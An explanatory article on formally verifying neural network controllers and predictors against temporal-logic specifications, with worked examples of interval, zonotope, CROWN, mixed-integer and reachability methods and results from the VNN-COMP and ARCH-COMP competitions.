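# Verifying neural network controllers and predictors against temporal specifications, and the difficulty of guaranteeing robustness to inputs

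## What does it mean to verify a learned controller or predictor over time?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that it has a stated property. Much of the research concerns properties of a single pass through the network, such as a condition on the label it gives an image. A network that drives a car issues a new command many times a second, and each command changes the situation in which it issues the next one. The relevant requirements here cover the car's behavior over time, for example "always keep a safe distance" or "reach the goal within ten seconds".

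### Networks that act and networks that forecast

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another, built up in layers. In the standard form, which Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) describe in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, each layer multiplies its input list x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to every entry of Wx + b. A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A network with two such units, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), computes the absolute value of x. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, which makes the function piecewise linear. Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but with far more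 pieces.

After training, the weights are fixed, and anyone who has them can compute the output for any particular input. But it is difficult to prove that a property holds for all inputs.

A controller is a function, here a neural network, that maps the observed state of a physical system to an action. Control engineers call the physical system the plant and represent it with equations of motion. The controller and plant together form a closed loop, which *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes one time step at a time. At each step, the controller receives an observation of the current state and returns an action. The state and action together determine a set of possible next states, and the cycle repeats. There can be more than one possible next state because the surroundings may be uncertain. For example, a gust of wind or another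 driver can change how the system moves. Some controllers carry a memory from step to step, so their actions depend on earlier observations too.

Real plants change continuously, while digital controllers act at intervals. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in which developers of verification tools try to prove properties of closed loops with neural controllers. The plants in these loops follow differential equations of the form ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the controller's output. The controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant between readings.

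A predictor, such as a network that estimates where a pedestrian will be in three seconds, forecasts future values of a signal or trajectory without acting on it. An error in the forecast does not by itself affect the next input, so a predictor lacks the feedback that makes closed loops hard to analyse. If a car's planning software brakes or swerves based on the forecast, the loop closes again, and the predictor and planner together act as the controller.

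### Why good test runs prove nothing about the remaining ones

A run is one course of events from one starting state. Testing a controller means simulating a finite number of runs and checking each against the requirement. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describe this practice for electronic circuits, where engineers favour it for its simplicity. They note that it catches faults but does not guarantee correctness. Verification is stricter because, as Hosseini and colleagues state, a system satisfies a requirement only if every run from every permitted starting state satisfies it.

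The permitted starting states usually fill a continuous region, so any finite set of tests leaves almost all of them untried. In ARCH-COMP's double pendulum problem, two joined rods start with both angles and both angular velocities between 1.0 and 1.3, and the controller has to keep all four values within fixed bounds. Sasaki and colleagues report that one of the problem's two controllers violates these bounds when all four values start at 1.3, an extreme corner of the region. If, hypothetically, failures occurred only when all four values started in the top tenth of their ranges, a randomly chosen start would have a one in ten thousand chance of falling there. With twelve uncertain quantities instead of four, the chance would be one in a trillion.

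A run that violates the requirement is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim of safety. Falsification is the deliberate search for a counterexample. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class it as effective for finding bugs but weaker than verification, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

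To cover infinitely many runs at once, verifiers compute with sets. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, starting from anywhere in the permitted region. If none of the reachable sets contains an unsafe state, every run is safe. Exact reachable sets are usually impractical to compute for a neural network in a closed loop, so tools compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximations contain no unsafe states, the system is still proven safe. If one does contain unsafe states, the real system may never enter them, so the tool can't draw a conclusion. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this result as a "don't know" state, in which the property is true but the verifier can't prove it.

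The spacecraft docking problem in ARCH-COMP has been open for some time, with neither a proof nor a counterexample for the full range of starting velocities. Simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computes for them "explodes over time", in the words of Sasaki and colleagues. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove the requirement only after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

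A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as predicting every true property to be true. A program that answered "true" to everything would be complete by that definition, so completeness is worth little without soundness. Verifiers that over-approximate gain soundness but lose completeness.

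The main competition for single-pass verification penalises wrong answers much more heavily than it rewards correct ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a correct "holds" or "violated" earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150. A tool that guessed would have to be right more than fifteen times in sixteen to gain points on average. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a specific input, and the organisers run the network on that input to check.

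### Writing the requirement down

"Keep a safe distance" is too vague to prove because it specifies neither the distance nor how long to keep it. Temporal logics make such requirements precise by applying a few operators about time to simple statements that are true or false at each moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) works on sequences of discrete steps. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which works on real-valued signals such as speed or distance. STL attaches a time interval to each operator, and its basic statements are comparisons, such as "speed is at most 30".

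| Formula | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p | p holds at the next step | the step after the light turns amber, it is red |
| F p | p holds eventually, now or later | the robot reaches the charging station |
| G p | p holds always | the robot stays within wifi range |
| p U q | p holds until q does, and q does come true | the door stays locked until someone enters the code |
| F[0,10] p | p holds at some moment in the next 10 seconds | the vehicle reaches its parking bay within 10 seconds |
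| G[0.5,1] p | p holds throughout the interval from 0.5 to 1 second | the pendulum's angle stays between 0 and 1 during that half second |
| p U[0,20] q | q holds at some moment within 20 seconds, and p holds up to then | speed stays below 15 until the car leaves the roadworks, within 20 seconds |

Many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. The symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ⇒ (implies) keep their usual meanings, and operators can nest. For instance, G F p requires p to hold infinitely often, which can specify a patrol. In an example from Maler and Ničković, whenever a trigger signal rises, the size of a signal x must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. In symbols, this is G(trigger rises ⇒ F[0,600] G[0,300] |x| < 1).

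The order of the symbols in a temporal formula can change what it requires. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) give a formula for an office robot that should, among other things, avoid an epoxy floor, and they write this part as ¬G epoxy. By their own definitions, that clause requires only that the robot not be on the epoxy forever, so a robot that spent all but one moment there would satisfy it. The formula that keeps the robot off the epoxy is G ¬epoxy. A verifier given the wrong version would return a correct proof of a useless property, so somebody has to check that the formula matches the intention, which no proof tool can do alone.

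Requirements also differ in what it takes to show that they have been violated. A safety requirement has the form "never", as in "the car never comes too close". Any violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite recording is enough to show it. A liveness requirement has the form "eventually", as in "the robot eventually reaches the charger". No finite recording can show a violation, because the robot might still reach the charger after the recording stops. A counterexample has to be an endless run, such as one that repeats the same states forever without reaching the charger. Real tasks often combine the two types, as in "complete the mission and never hit an obstacle".

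For a verifier, a time-bounded "eventually" is much closer to "never" than to an open-ended "eventually," because a finite recording can refute it. "Reach the charger within ten seconds" resembles a liveness property, but a ten-second recording shows whether the system met it. Hosseini and colleagues express this formally by unfolding an operator with a limit of k steps into a finite combination of statements about the next k steps.

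### By how much does a run satisfy a formula?

Two runs can both satisfy a formula even though one is closer to violating it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with two signals and the rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one does so "barely", and adding a little noise makes it fail.

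The STL margin is a number that captures the difference. It is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it, and its size measures by how much. (At exactly zero the signal sits on the boundary.) Tumova and colleagues, following Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, build it up from the parts of the formula:

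- For a comparison μ(x) ≥ 0, the margin at a given time is simply the value μ(x) at that time.
- For "not p", the margin of p changes sign.
- For "p and q", the margin is the smaller of the two.
- For "always p" over an interval, it is the minimum of p's margin over the interval.
- For "eventually p" over an interval, it is the maximum.

The last two rules use the smallest margin over time for "always", because the property must hold at every moment, and the largest for "eventually", because it needs to hold only once. "p until q" combines them. Each moment at which q might come true gets a value, which is the smaller of q's margin at that moment and p's smallest margin up to then. The margin of the whole formula is the largest of these values.

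The literature calls this number "robustness", but in research on neural networks the word usually describes how a network responds to changes in its inputs. A network is locally robust at an input x* if small changes to x* do not materially change its output. For a classifier, Szász and colleagues define this to mean that every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε receives the same label as x*. Here ε is the largest permitted change, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a change, often as the largest change in any single coordinate. A controller outputs a command instead of a label, so the condition becomes that the command stays within an allowed set for every such x. Local robustness covers only this neighbourhood of x*. Global robustness requires that no two nearby inputs anywhere in the input region produce materially different outputs.

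Neither property implies the other. A car may finish a run with a twenty-metre margin even though a slightly different sensor reading at some point would have made its controller accelerate instead of brake. Another controller may respond smoothly to every change in its input and still steer the car into a wall. Below, "STL margin" means the number attached to a run, and "robustness" means robustness to inputs.

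### A worked case: adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it when the car in front gets too close. In the ARCH-COMP version, two cars drive in line, each with a position, a speed v and an acceleration a. Each car's acceleration follows its command c with a short lag, according to ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where the last term represents air drag. From time zero, the lead car brakes with a constant command of −2. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the command for the rear car. The network's five inputs are the set speed (30), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the rear car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed between the two cars.

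The requirement is that for five seconds the distance D stay at or above 10 + 1.4 × own speed. As an STL formula:

G[0,5] (D − 10 − 1.4 v ≥ 0), where v is the speed of the car behind.

The controller issues ten commands a second for five seconds, so it makes fifty decisions in a row. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The car behind starts between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and both accelerations start at zero. In the worst case, the lead car starts at 90 and the follower at 11, 79 metres apart, with the follower at its highest starting speed of 30.2. The required distance is then 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres, so every run begins with at least 79 − 52.28 = 26.72 metres to spare.

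A controller can meet this requirement without driving skilfully. If the car behind ignored the braking and held 30.2 metres per second throughout, the equations above give a distance of about 67 metres after five seconds, some 15 metres more than the formula requires. To break the requirement, the network would have to speed up towards the braking car, with a command of roughly 0.9 for the whole five seconds or a stronger one for less time. A proof has to rule out such behaviour from any untested start, and all four tools in the 2026 competition did so.

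The following run is invented rather than simulated, and it shows how the margin works. The driver accelerates towards the lead car and then brakes hard.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Own speed (m/s) | Required distance (m) | To spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 30 | 52.0 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 79 | 32 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 76 | 34 | 57.6 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 70 | 35 | 59.0 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 64 | 30 | 52.0 | 12.0 |
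| 5 | 60 | 24 | 43.6 | 16.4 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the last column, so the STL margin is 11, which occurs at the third second. After that, the distance keeps shrinking, but the required distance shrinks faster because the car is slowing down.

An "eventually" formula on the same run could require own speed to fall to 25 metres per second or less within five seconds. The values of 25 − v are −5, −7, −9, −10, −5 and 1. The maximum is 1, so the run satisfies the formula by one metre per second. With a deadline of four seconds, the last value is excluded and the margin falls to −5.

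Joining the distance formula and the five-second speed formula with "and" gives a margin of min(11, 1) = 1, but this compares metres with metres per second, so the result depends on the choice of units. A margin of 11 also does not mean that every measurement may be off by 11. If the distance is off by 5 metres and the speed by 4 metres per second, the errors use up 5 + 1.4 × 4 = 10.6 of the margin and the run still passes, but errors of 11 in both would exceed the margin. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by measuring each comparison as a distance in the space of signal values. They prove that, with this definition, every signal closer to the original than the margin satisfies the same formula.

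The table also doesn't show what happens between its rows. The requirement could fail between the third and fourth second only if the spare distance dropped from 11 to zero and rose back to 12 within that second, which no ordinary car could manage. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions of this kind, under which samples are enough to show whether a requirement holds in continuous time.

So far we have considered one run. Besides the network, a proof about every run needs a model of the plant, a set of initial states and a formula. In the cruise control case these are the equations for the two cars, the ranges of starting positions and speeds, and the five-second distance rule. (For a predictor that only forecasts, a description of the input histories it may receive replaces the plant and its initial states.) Changing any of these three changes the theorem and sometimes reverses the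 answer. Three ARCH-COMP tools proved that a single pendulum's controller meets its requirement when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, treats the controller as acting continuously, and the same network then fails from a corner of the same starting region. The formula can also be stricter than the requirement described in words. The cruise control benchmark is described as a test of whether the cars collide, but at 30 metres per second its formula fails once the gap drops below 52 metres. A proof of the formula therefore rules out a collision, but a counterexample might show only that a car followed too closely.

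## How does a verifier prove something about one pass through a network?

A proof about a closed loop contains many smaller proofs about the network alone. At each step, the verifier takes the set of inputs the controller might receive and determines which outputs could result. In the cruise control case, it does this fifty times. The methods are the same whether the network steers, forecasts or labels images.

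*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a network small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between 0 and 1, and its two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). The output y is the sum of the two neurons. If x1 ≥ x2, both neurons pass on their inputs unchanged and y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. Otherwise the second neuron outputs zero and y = x1 + x2. In both cases y lies between 0 and 2.

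Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 2.5, which holds. With two neurons, a person can prove it by checking each case, as above. With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 cases, so verifiers first try methods that avoid listing them.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network. Here x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2] and x1 − x2 in [−1, 1]. Applying ReLU to the ends of each interval gives [0, 2] and [0, 1], and adding these gives [0, 3] for the output. The calculation is sound because no step discards a possible value, but the upper bound of 3 exceeds 2.5, so it doesn't prove the requirement.

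An output of 3 would need x1 + x2 = 2, which requires both inputs to be 1, and x1 − x2 = 1, which requires x2 to be 0. The intervals leave out the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. In a deep network, this kind of loss builds up from layer to layer.

### Zonotopes, and stable and unstable neurons

A zonotope is a set that keeps track of shared inputs. It has a centre and a list of directions, called generators, and it contains every point reachable from the centre by moving along each generator by a factor between −1 and 1. For the input square, the centre is (0.5, 0.5), so

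x1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2, with e1 and e2 between −1 and 1.

The linear part of a layer turns these expressions into others of the same kind, with no loss:

- x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, with range [0, 2]
- x1 − x2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2, with range [−1, 1]

The ranges match the intervals, but both expressions now contain e1 and e2. If a later layer subtracted the second from the first, the e1 terms would cancel and leave 1 + e2, which has the correct range of [0, 2], whereas interval arithmetic would give [−1, 3].

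The first neuron's input is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing, and the neuron is called stable. A neuron whose input is never positive is also stable, because it always outputs zero. The second neuron is unstable, since its input can have either sign. Its ReLU has a kink inside the input range, so no linear expression matches it exactly over that range.

For each unstable neuron, the verifier uses a linear expression plus an error term with a new generator. Athavale and colleagues replace ReLU(x1 − x2) with 0.25·e1 − 0.25·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3, which is half the neuron's input plus an error between 0 and 1. Adding the first neuron gives

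y = 1.5 + 0.75·e1 + 0.25·e2 + 0.5·e3, with range [0, 3].

This is no better than the intervals, but the error term is wider than necessary. For an input t between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) exceeds t/2 by |t|/2, which is at most 0.5. An error term of 0.25 + 0.25·e3 covers this and narrows the output range to [0, 2.5], which is just enough to prove the requirement.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input region as well as the weights. If x1 were at least 0.6 and x2 at most 0.5, then x1 − x2 would always be positive, both neurons would be stable and the zonotope would be exact. Small regions are usually easier to verify because more neurons are stable in them.

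How hard a function is to verify also depends on how the network computes it. For example, the stable neuron x1 + x2 has the same value as 1 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), which uses two unstable neurons. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the VNN-COMP competition, similarly makes networks harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the function.

### Linear bounds: CROWN

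CROWN bounds each neuron between two straight lines and works backwards from the output. For an unstable neuron with input t between l and u, the line through the two ends of the graph lies above the ReLU, so ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l). Any line α·t with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives

α·(x1 − x2) ≤ ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2.

To bound y from above, the verifier substitutes the upper line for the second neuron:

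y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5.

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 2.5 when both inputs are 1. For a neuron with a negative weight in the output, the verifier would substitute the lower line instead. In a deeper network, it repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the bounds remain sound if the search stops early, though they may be looser. In the example, adjusting α doesn't help because the lower bound is 0 for every α.

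If we tighten the requirement to y ≤ 2.2, it is still true, but the bound of 2.5 can't prove it. The upper line is already the lowest one that stays above the ReLU on [−1, 1], so choosing a different upper line won't help.

### Exact encoding as a mixed-integer program

A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also contains variables that must be whole numbers, and these can describe a ReLU exactly. The verifier gives the second neuron, with output z, a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

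- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ x1 − x2
- z ≤ a
- z ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − a

If a = 1, these constraints force z = x1 − x2 and x1 ≥ x2. If a = 0, they force z = 0 and x1 ≤ x2. Stable neurons need no such variable. Maximising x1 + x2 + z then gives exactly 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 2.2. The same result also refutes y ≤ 1.9, because the solver returns an input at which y is 2.

Solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Here that gives 2.5, with both inputs at 1 and a = 0.5. CROWN gave the same answer, and to improve on it the solver has to try a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

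### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each one. A verifier can do this with CROWN or zonotopes instead of a general-purpose solver. If it splits on the sign of x1 − x2, the output is 2·x1 in one case and x1 + x2 in the other. Both are at most 2, and the two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 2.2 holds.

In this network, the bounds are right even if the calculation ignores the inequality that defines the case. In a larger network, ignoring it loses information. For example, in the case x1 ≥ x2, bounding x1 − x2 over the whole square gives a minimum of −1 instead of 0. The β-CROWN method includes the splits' inequalities in the linear bounds. Star sets similarly add linear inequalities on the factors of a zonotope. Here the inequality e1 ≥ e2 cuts the square to a triangle, which no zonotope can represent because zonotopes are symmetric about their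 centres.

If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits on another unstable neuron. Once it has fixed the sign of every neuron's input, the network is linear and a linear program settles the case. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k such cases, so the procedure always finishes, but it can take too long to be practical. Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that, under a standard assumption, adding random noise to the weights does not remove this worst case.

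Verifiers can also split the input region. If we cut the range of x2 into k equal slices and use plain intervals on each, the upper bound on y is 2 + 1/k. Two slices are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5 and five are enough to prove y ≤ 2.2, but no number of slices is enough to prove y ≤ 2, even though it is true. Cutting each of n inputs into k slices produces k^n boxes, so splitting works best for networks with few inputs.

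| Method | Upper bound on y | Complete for ReLU networks? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 | No | About two ordinary passes through the network |
| Zonotopes | 3, or 2.5 with the tighter error term | No | Grows with the number of inputs and unstable neurons |
| CROWN | 2.5 | No | A backward pass from each layer that needs bounds |
| MILP | 2 | Yes | Up to 2^k cases for k unstable neurons |
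| Branch and bound on neurons | 2 | Yes | The same worst case, but cheap bounds often settle many cases at once |

All five methods are sound in exact arithmetic, though computers round their numbers.

### What current tools can verify

One of the oldest test problems is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Reluplex, an early complete verifier from 2017, introduced ten properties to check on them. Checking a property originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within 116 seconds each. Both better algorithms and faster hardware contributed to this gain.

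α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, won the verification competition VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 2,575 instances in the main track, compared with 2,437 for NeuralSAT and 2,092 for PyRAT. In the 2026 main track, it solved 94% of 3,373 instances. The two years used different benchmarks, so the totals don't measure progress.

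| Tool (2026 main track) | Solved | Proved | Violation found | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

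SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how far a verifier can get without splitting. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and, if that fails, tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Some of the overall gap is also due to SuperSimple running without a graphics processor and having results for fewer benchmarks.

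The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in 2026 was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most neurons stable. On two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, the same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties. That benchmark excluded instances that a basic CROWN-like method could prove.

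### How often are the verdicts wrong?

The competition can catch a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be better at this problem, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers removed instances for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong or invalid answers on other benchmarks.

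An earlier tool, Marabou, turned out to be unsound on this kind of network. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou, which finished third that year, passed the transformer problems to a commercial solver. The solver could return a result of "no counterexample" on problems where the developers expected one.

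Some benchmarks avoid this difficulty because their designers know the answers in advance. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find, and it accounts for α,β-CROWN's only penalty in 2026 and eight of NeuralSAT's. A new tool called Agate had the most wrong or invalid answers, 955. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so not all of these answers were false proofs.

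The count also depends on how strictly the organisers check counterexamples. In 2025, the tools gave 62 wrong answers when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, and 495 when the organisers allowed an error of one millionth. The looser rule accepted more counterexamples, and each one could cause another tool's proof to be counted as wrong. SobolBox gave 437 of the 495 wrong answers. It estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, so its range can be too narrow.

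For 2026, the organisers let only exact counterexamples overturn a proof, but they still gave full points for nearly exact ones. This seems to have left a contradiction in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control. Of its 50 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 while two other tools each reported 17 violations, so at least one instance received both verdicts, yet no tool lost points. In the longer term, the organisers aim to make tools supply proofs that a separate program can check.

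### Beyond fixed weights and single images

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2026 version of a verifier based on star sets and compares several methods on 40 ACAS Xu instances. Interval bounds from a commercial library proved none of them. The exact star method, which splits at unstable neurons, proved 17 and reached the 15-minute time limit on another 17. The approximate star method, which is incomplete, proved 19 and took under a second on average. Given unlimited time, the exact method would have settled every instance.

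NNV3's main contribution is to extend star sets to new kinds of problem. Earlier versions varied only the input, but NNV3 can also vary the weights, which covers the rounding errors from storing weights with fewer bits. In one test on a classifier of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved that 69 of 100 images would keep their label if the weights in one layer shifted by up to 0.2% of their range. An earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 also handles short videos, networks that operate on graphs such as power grids, and some fairness properties. It does not yet support attention layers, the central component of transformers.

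For networks too large for a sound analysis, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and builds a set that should contain nearly all outputs. It checked three properties of an object detector in about two minutes each, using 9,230 calibration samples per property. It guarantees with 99.9% confidence that a new input drawn from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set. For a controller that acts ten times a second, a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean one output outside the set every 100 seconds on average. That figure assumes that the controller's inputs follow the sampled distribution, but in a closed loop they depend on its earlier actions.

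## How is a controller checked over many steps?

To prove the five-second distance rule for cruise control, a verifier has to track a set of states through fifty rounds of controller and plant. The set must include every reachable state without growing too large to prove the rule.

### One control period at a time

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the procedure for a controller that acts at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between. The verifier starts with the permitted initial states and repeats four operations in every control period:

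1. Bound the network's output over the current set of states.
2. Combine the states with the possible actions into one set of state-action pairs.
3. Push this set through the plant's equations of motion for one control period. The action stays constant, so the verifier treats it as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero.
4. Drop the action and keep the states, which form the starting set for the next period.

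In the first period of the cruise control problem, the verifier bounds the commands the network could issue over all permitted starting distances and speeds, then computes how both cars could move over the next 0.1 seconds. Operation 3 gives one set for the end of the period and a larger set that covers every moment within it. If the whole larger set satisfies a safety requirement, the cars cannot violate that requirement between the two control times.

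In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) show by induction that the procedure is sound. The first set contains every initial state. If the set at one step contains every state reachable at that step, and the next computation discards nothing, the same is true of the next set.

A shorter method is available when the plant also moves in discrete steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the plant f and the controller π into a single function g(x) = f(x, π(x)). It uses α,β-CROWN to bound g as though g were one larger network, then repeats the calculation from the resulting set.

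### Why small errors grow

If a plant's next state is x + u and its controller computes u = −0.5x, each step maps x to 0.5x, so the starting interval [−1, 1] halves each time. After ten steps, every state lies within ±0.001.

Suppose the verifier bounds the state and the action separately, with exact intervals of [−1, 1] for the state and [−0.5, 0.5] for the action. Adding them gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The step after that gives [−2.25, 2.25], and after ten steps the interval is about [−58, 58]. The computed intervals keep growing even though the controller brings every state closer to zero.

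A next state of 1.5 would require both x = 1 and u = 0.5, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this the dependency problem. When a variable appears several times in a calculation, many methods treat each appearance as a separate variable. The error compounds in a closed loop because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set.

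The verifier needs to track how the action depends on the state. If it writes the state as x = e, with e between −1 and 1, then the action is u = −0.5e and x + u = 0.5e, which is correct. A tighter bound on the network would not help here, since the interval for u is already exact.

With a real network, the verifier usually has to approximate the neurons as well. For example, a ReLU network could compute the same controller as u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). If x can be anywhere within ±w, both neurons are unstable. A zonotope replaces each with a linear expression plus an error, which gives u = −0.5x ± w/4. The next state is 0.5x ± w/4, so it lies within ±0.75w. The computed sets still shrink, but more slowly than the true ones.

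The shape of the sets can also cause errors. For example, if a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step and the initial set is an upright square, an upright box around the rotated square has to be √2 times as wide. A verifier that draws a new box at every step multiplies the width by √2 each time. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This is an example of the wrapping effect, a term that Sidrane and Tumova (2024) use in *TTT* for the error that builds up when a verifier computes each set from the previous approximate set alone. Zonotopes avoid the problem in this example because rotating a zonotope gives another zonotope.

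### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

Most plants follow differential equations that have no exact solution formula. Many tools therefore describe the state with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) build one by repeatedly substituting an approximate solution into the equations and integrating.

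For the equation ẋ = −x, with a starting value x₀ between 0.9 and 1.1 and a duration of a tenth of a second, the first approximation is that the state stays at x₀. Substituting this into the equation and integrating gives x₀ − x₀t, and repeating the step gives x₀(1 − t + t²/2). To bound the error, the verifier picks an interval, say ±0.001, adds it to the polynomial and repeats the step once more. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.0003, which is within the interval, and this proves that the true solution stays within ±0.001 of the polynomial. If the result had fallen outside the interval, the verifier would have tried a wider one.

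The polynomial contains x₀, so it keeps the link between the later state and the initial one. The error interval can grow quickly because later steps treat it as unrelated to x₀, much like the separately bounded action in the earlier example.

A polynomial zonotope keeps more of this information. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by one factor between −1 and 1, while a polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of factors. For example, the points (e, e²) form a piece of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent exactly because zonotopes are convex. Approximation errors get their own generators, which later steps can rotate and stretch instead of enclosing in a new box.

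Polynomial zonotopes can also approximate a neuron more closely. For an input x between −1 and 1, Kochdumper and colleagues replace ReLU(x) with 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25. The error then lies between −0.25 and 0, a range half as wide as with a linear expression. In the two-neuron controller, the squared terms cancel and the action becomes −0.5x ± w/8.

| How the verifier bounds the example | Change in width per step | Bound after ten steps |
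|---|---|---|
| Exactly | × 0.5 | ±0.001 |
| Quadratic expressions, link kept | × 0.625 | ±0.009 |
| Linear expressions, link kept | × 0.75 | ±0.056 |
| State and action separately | × 1.5 | ±58 |

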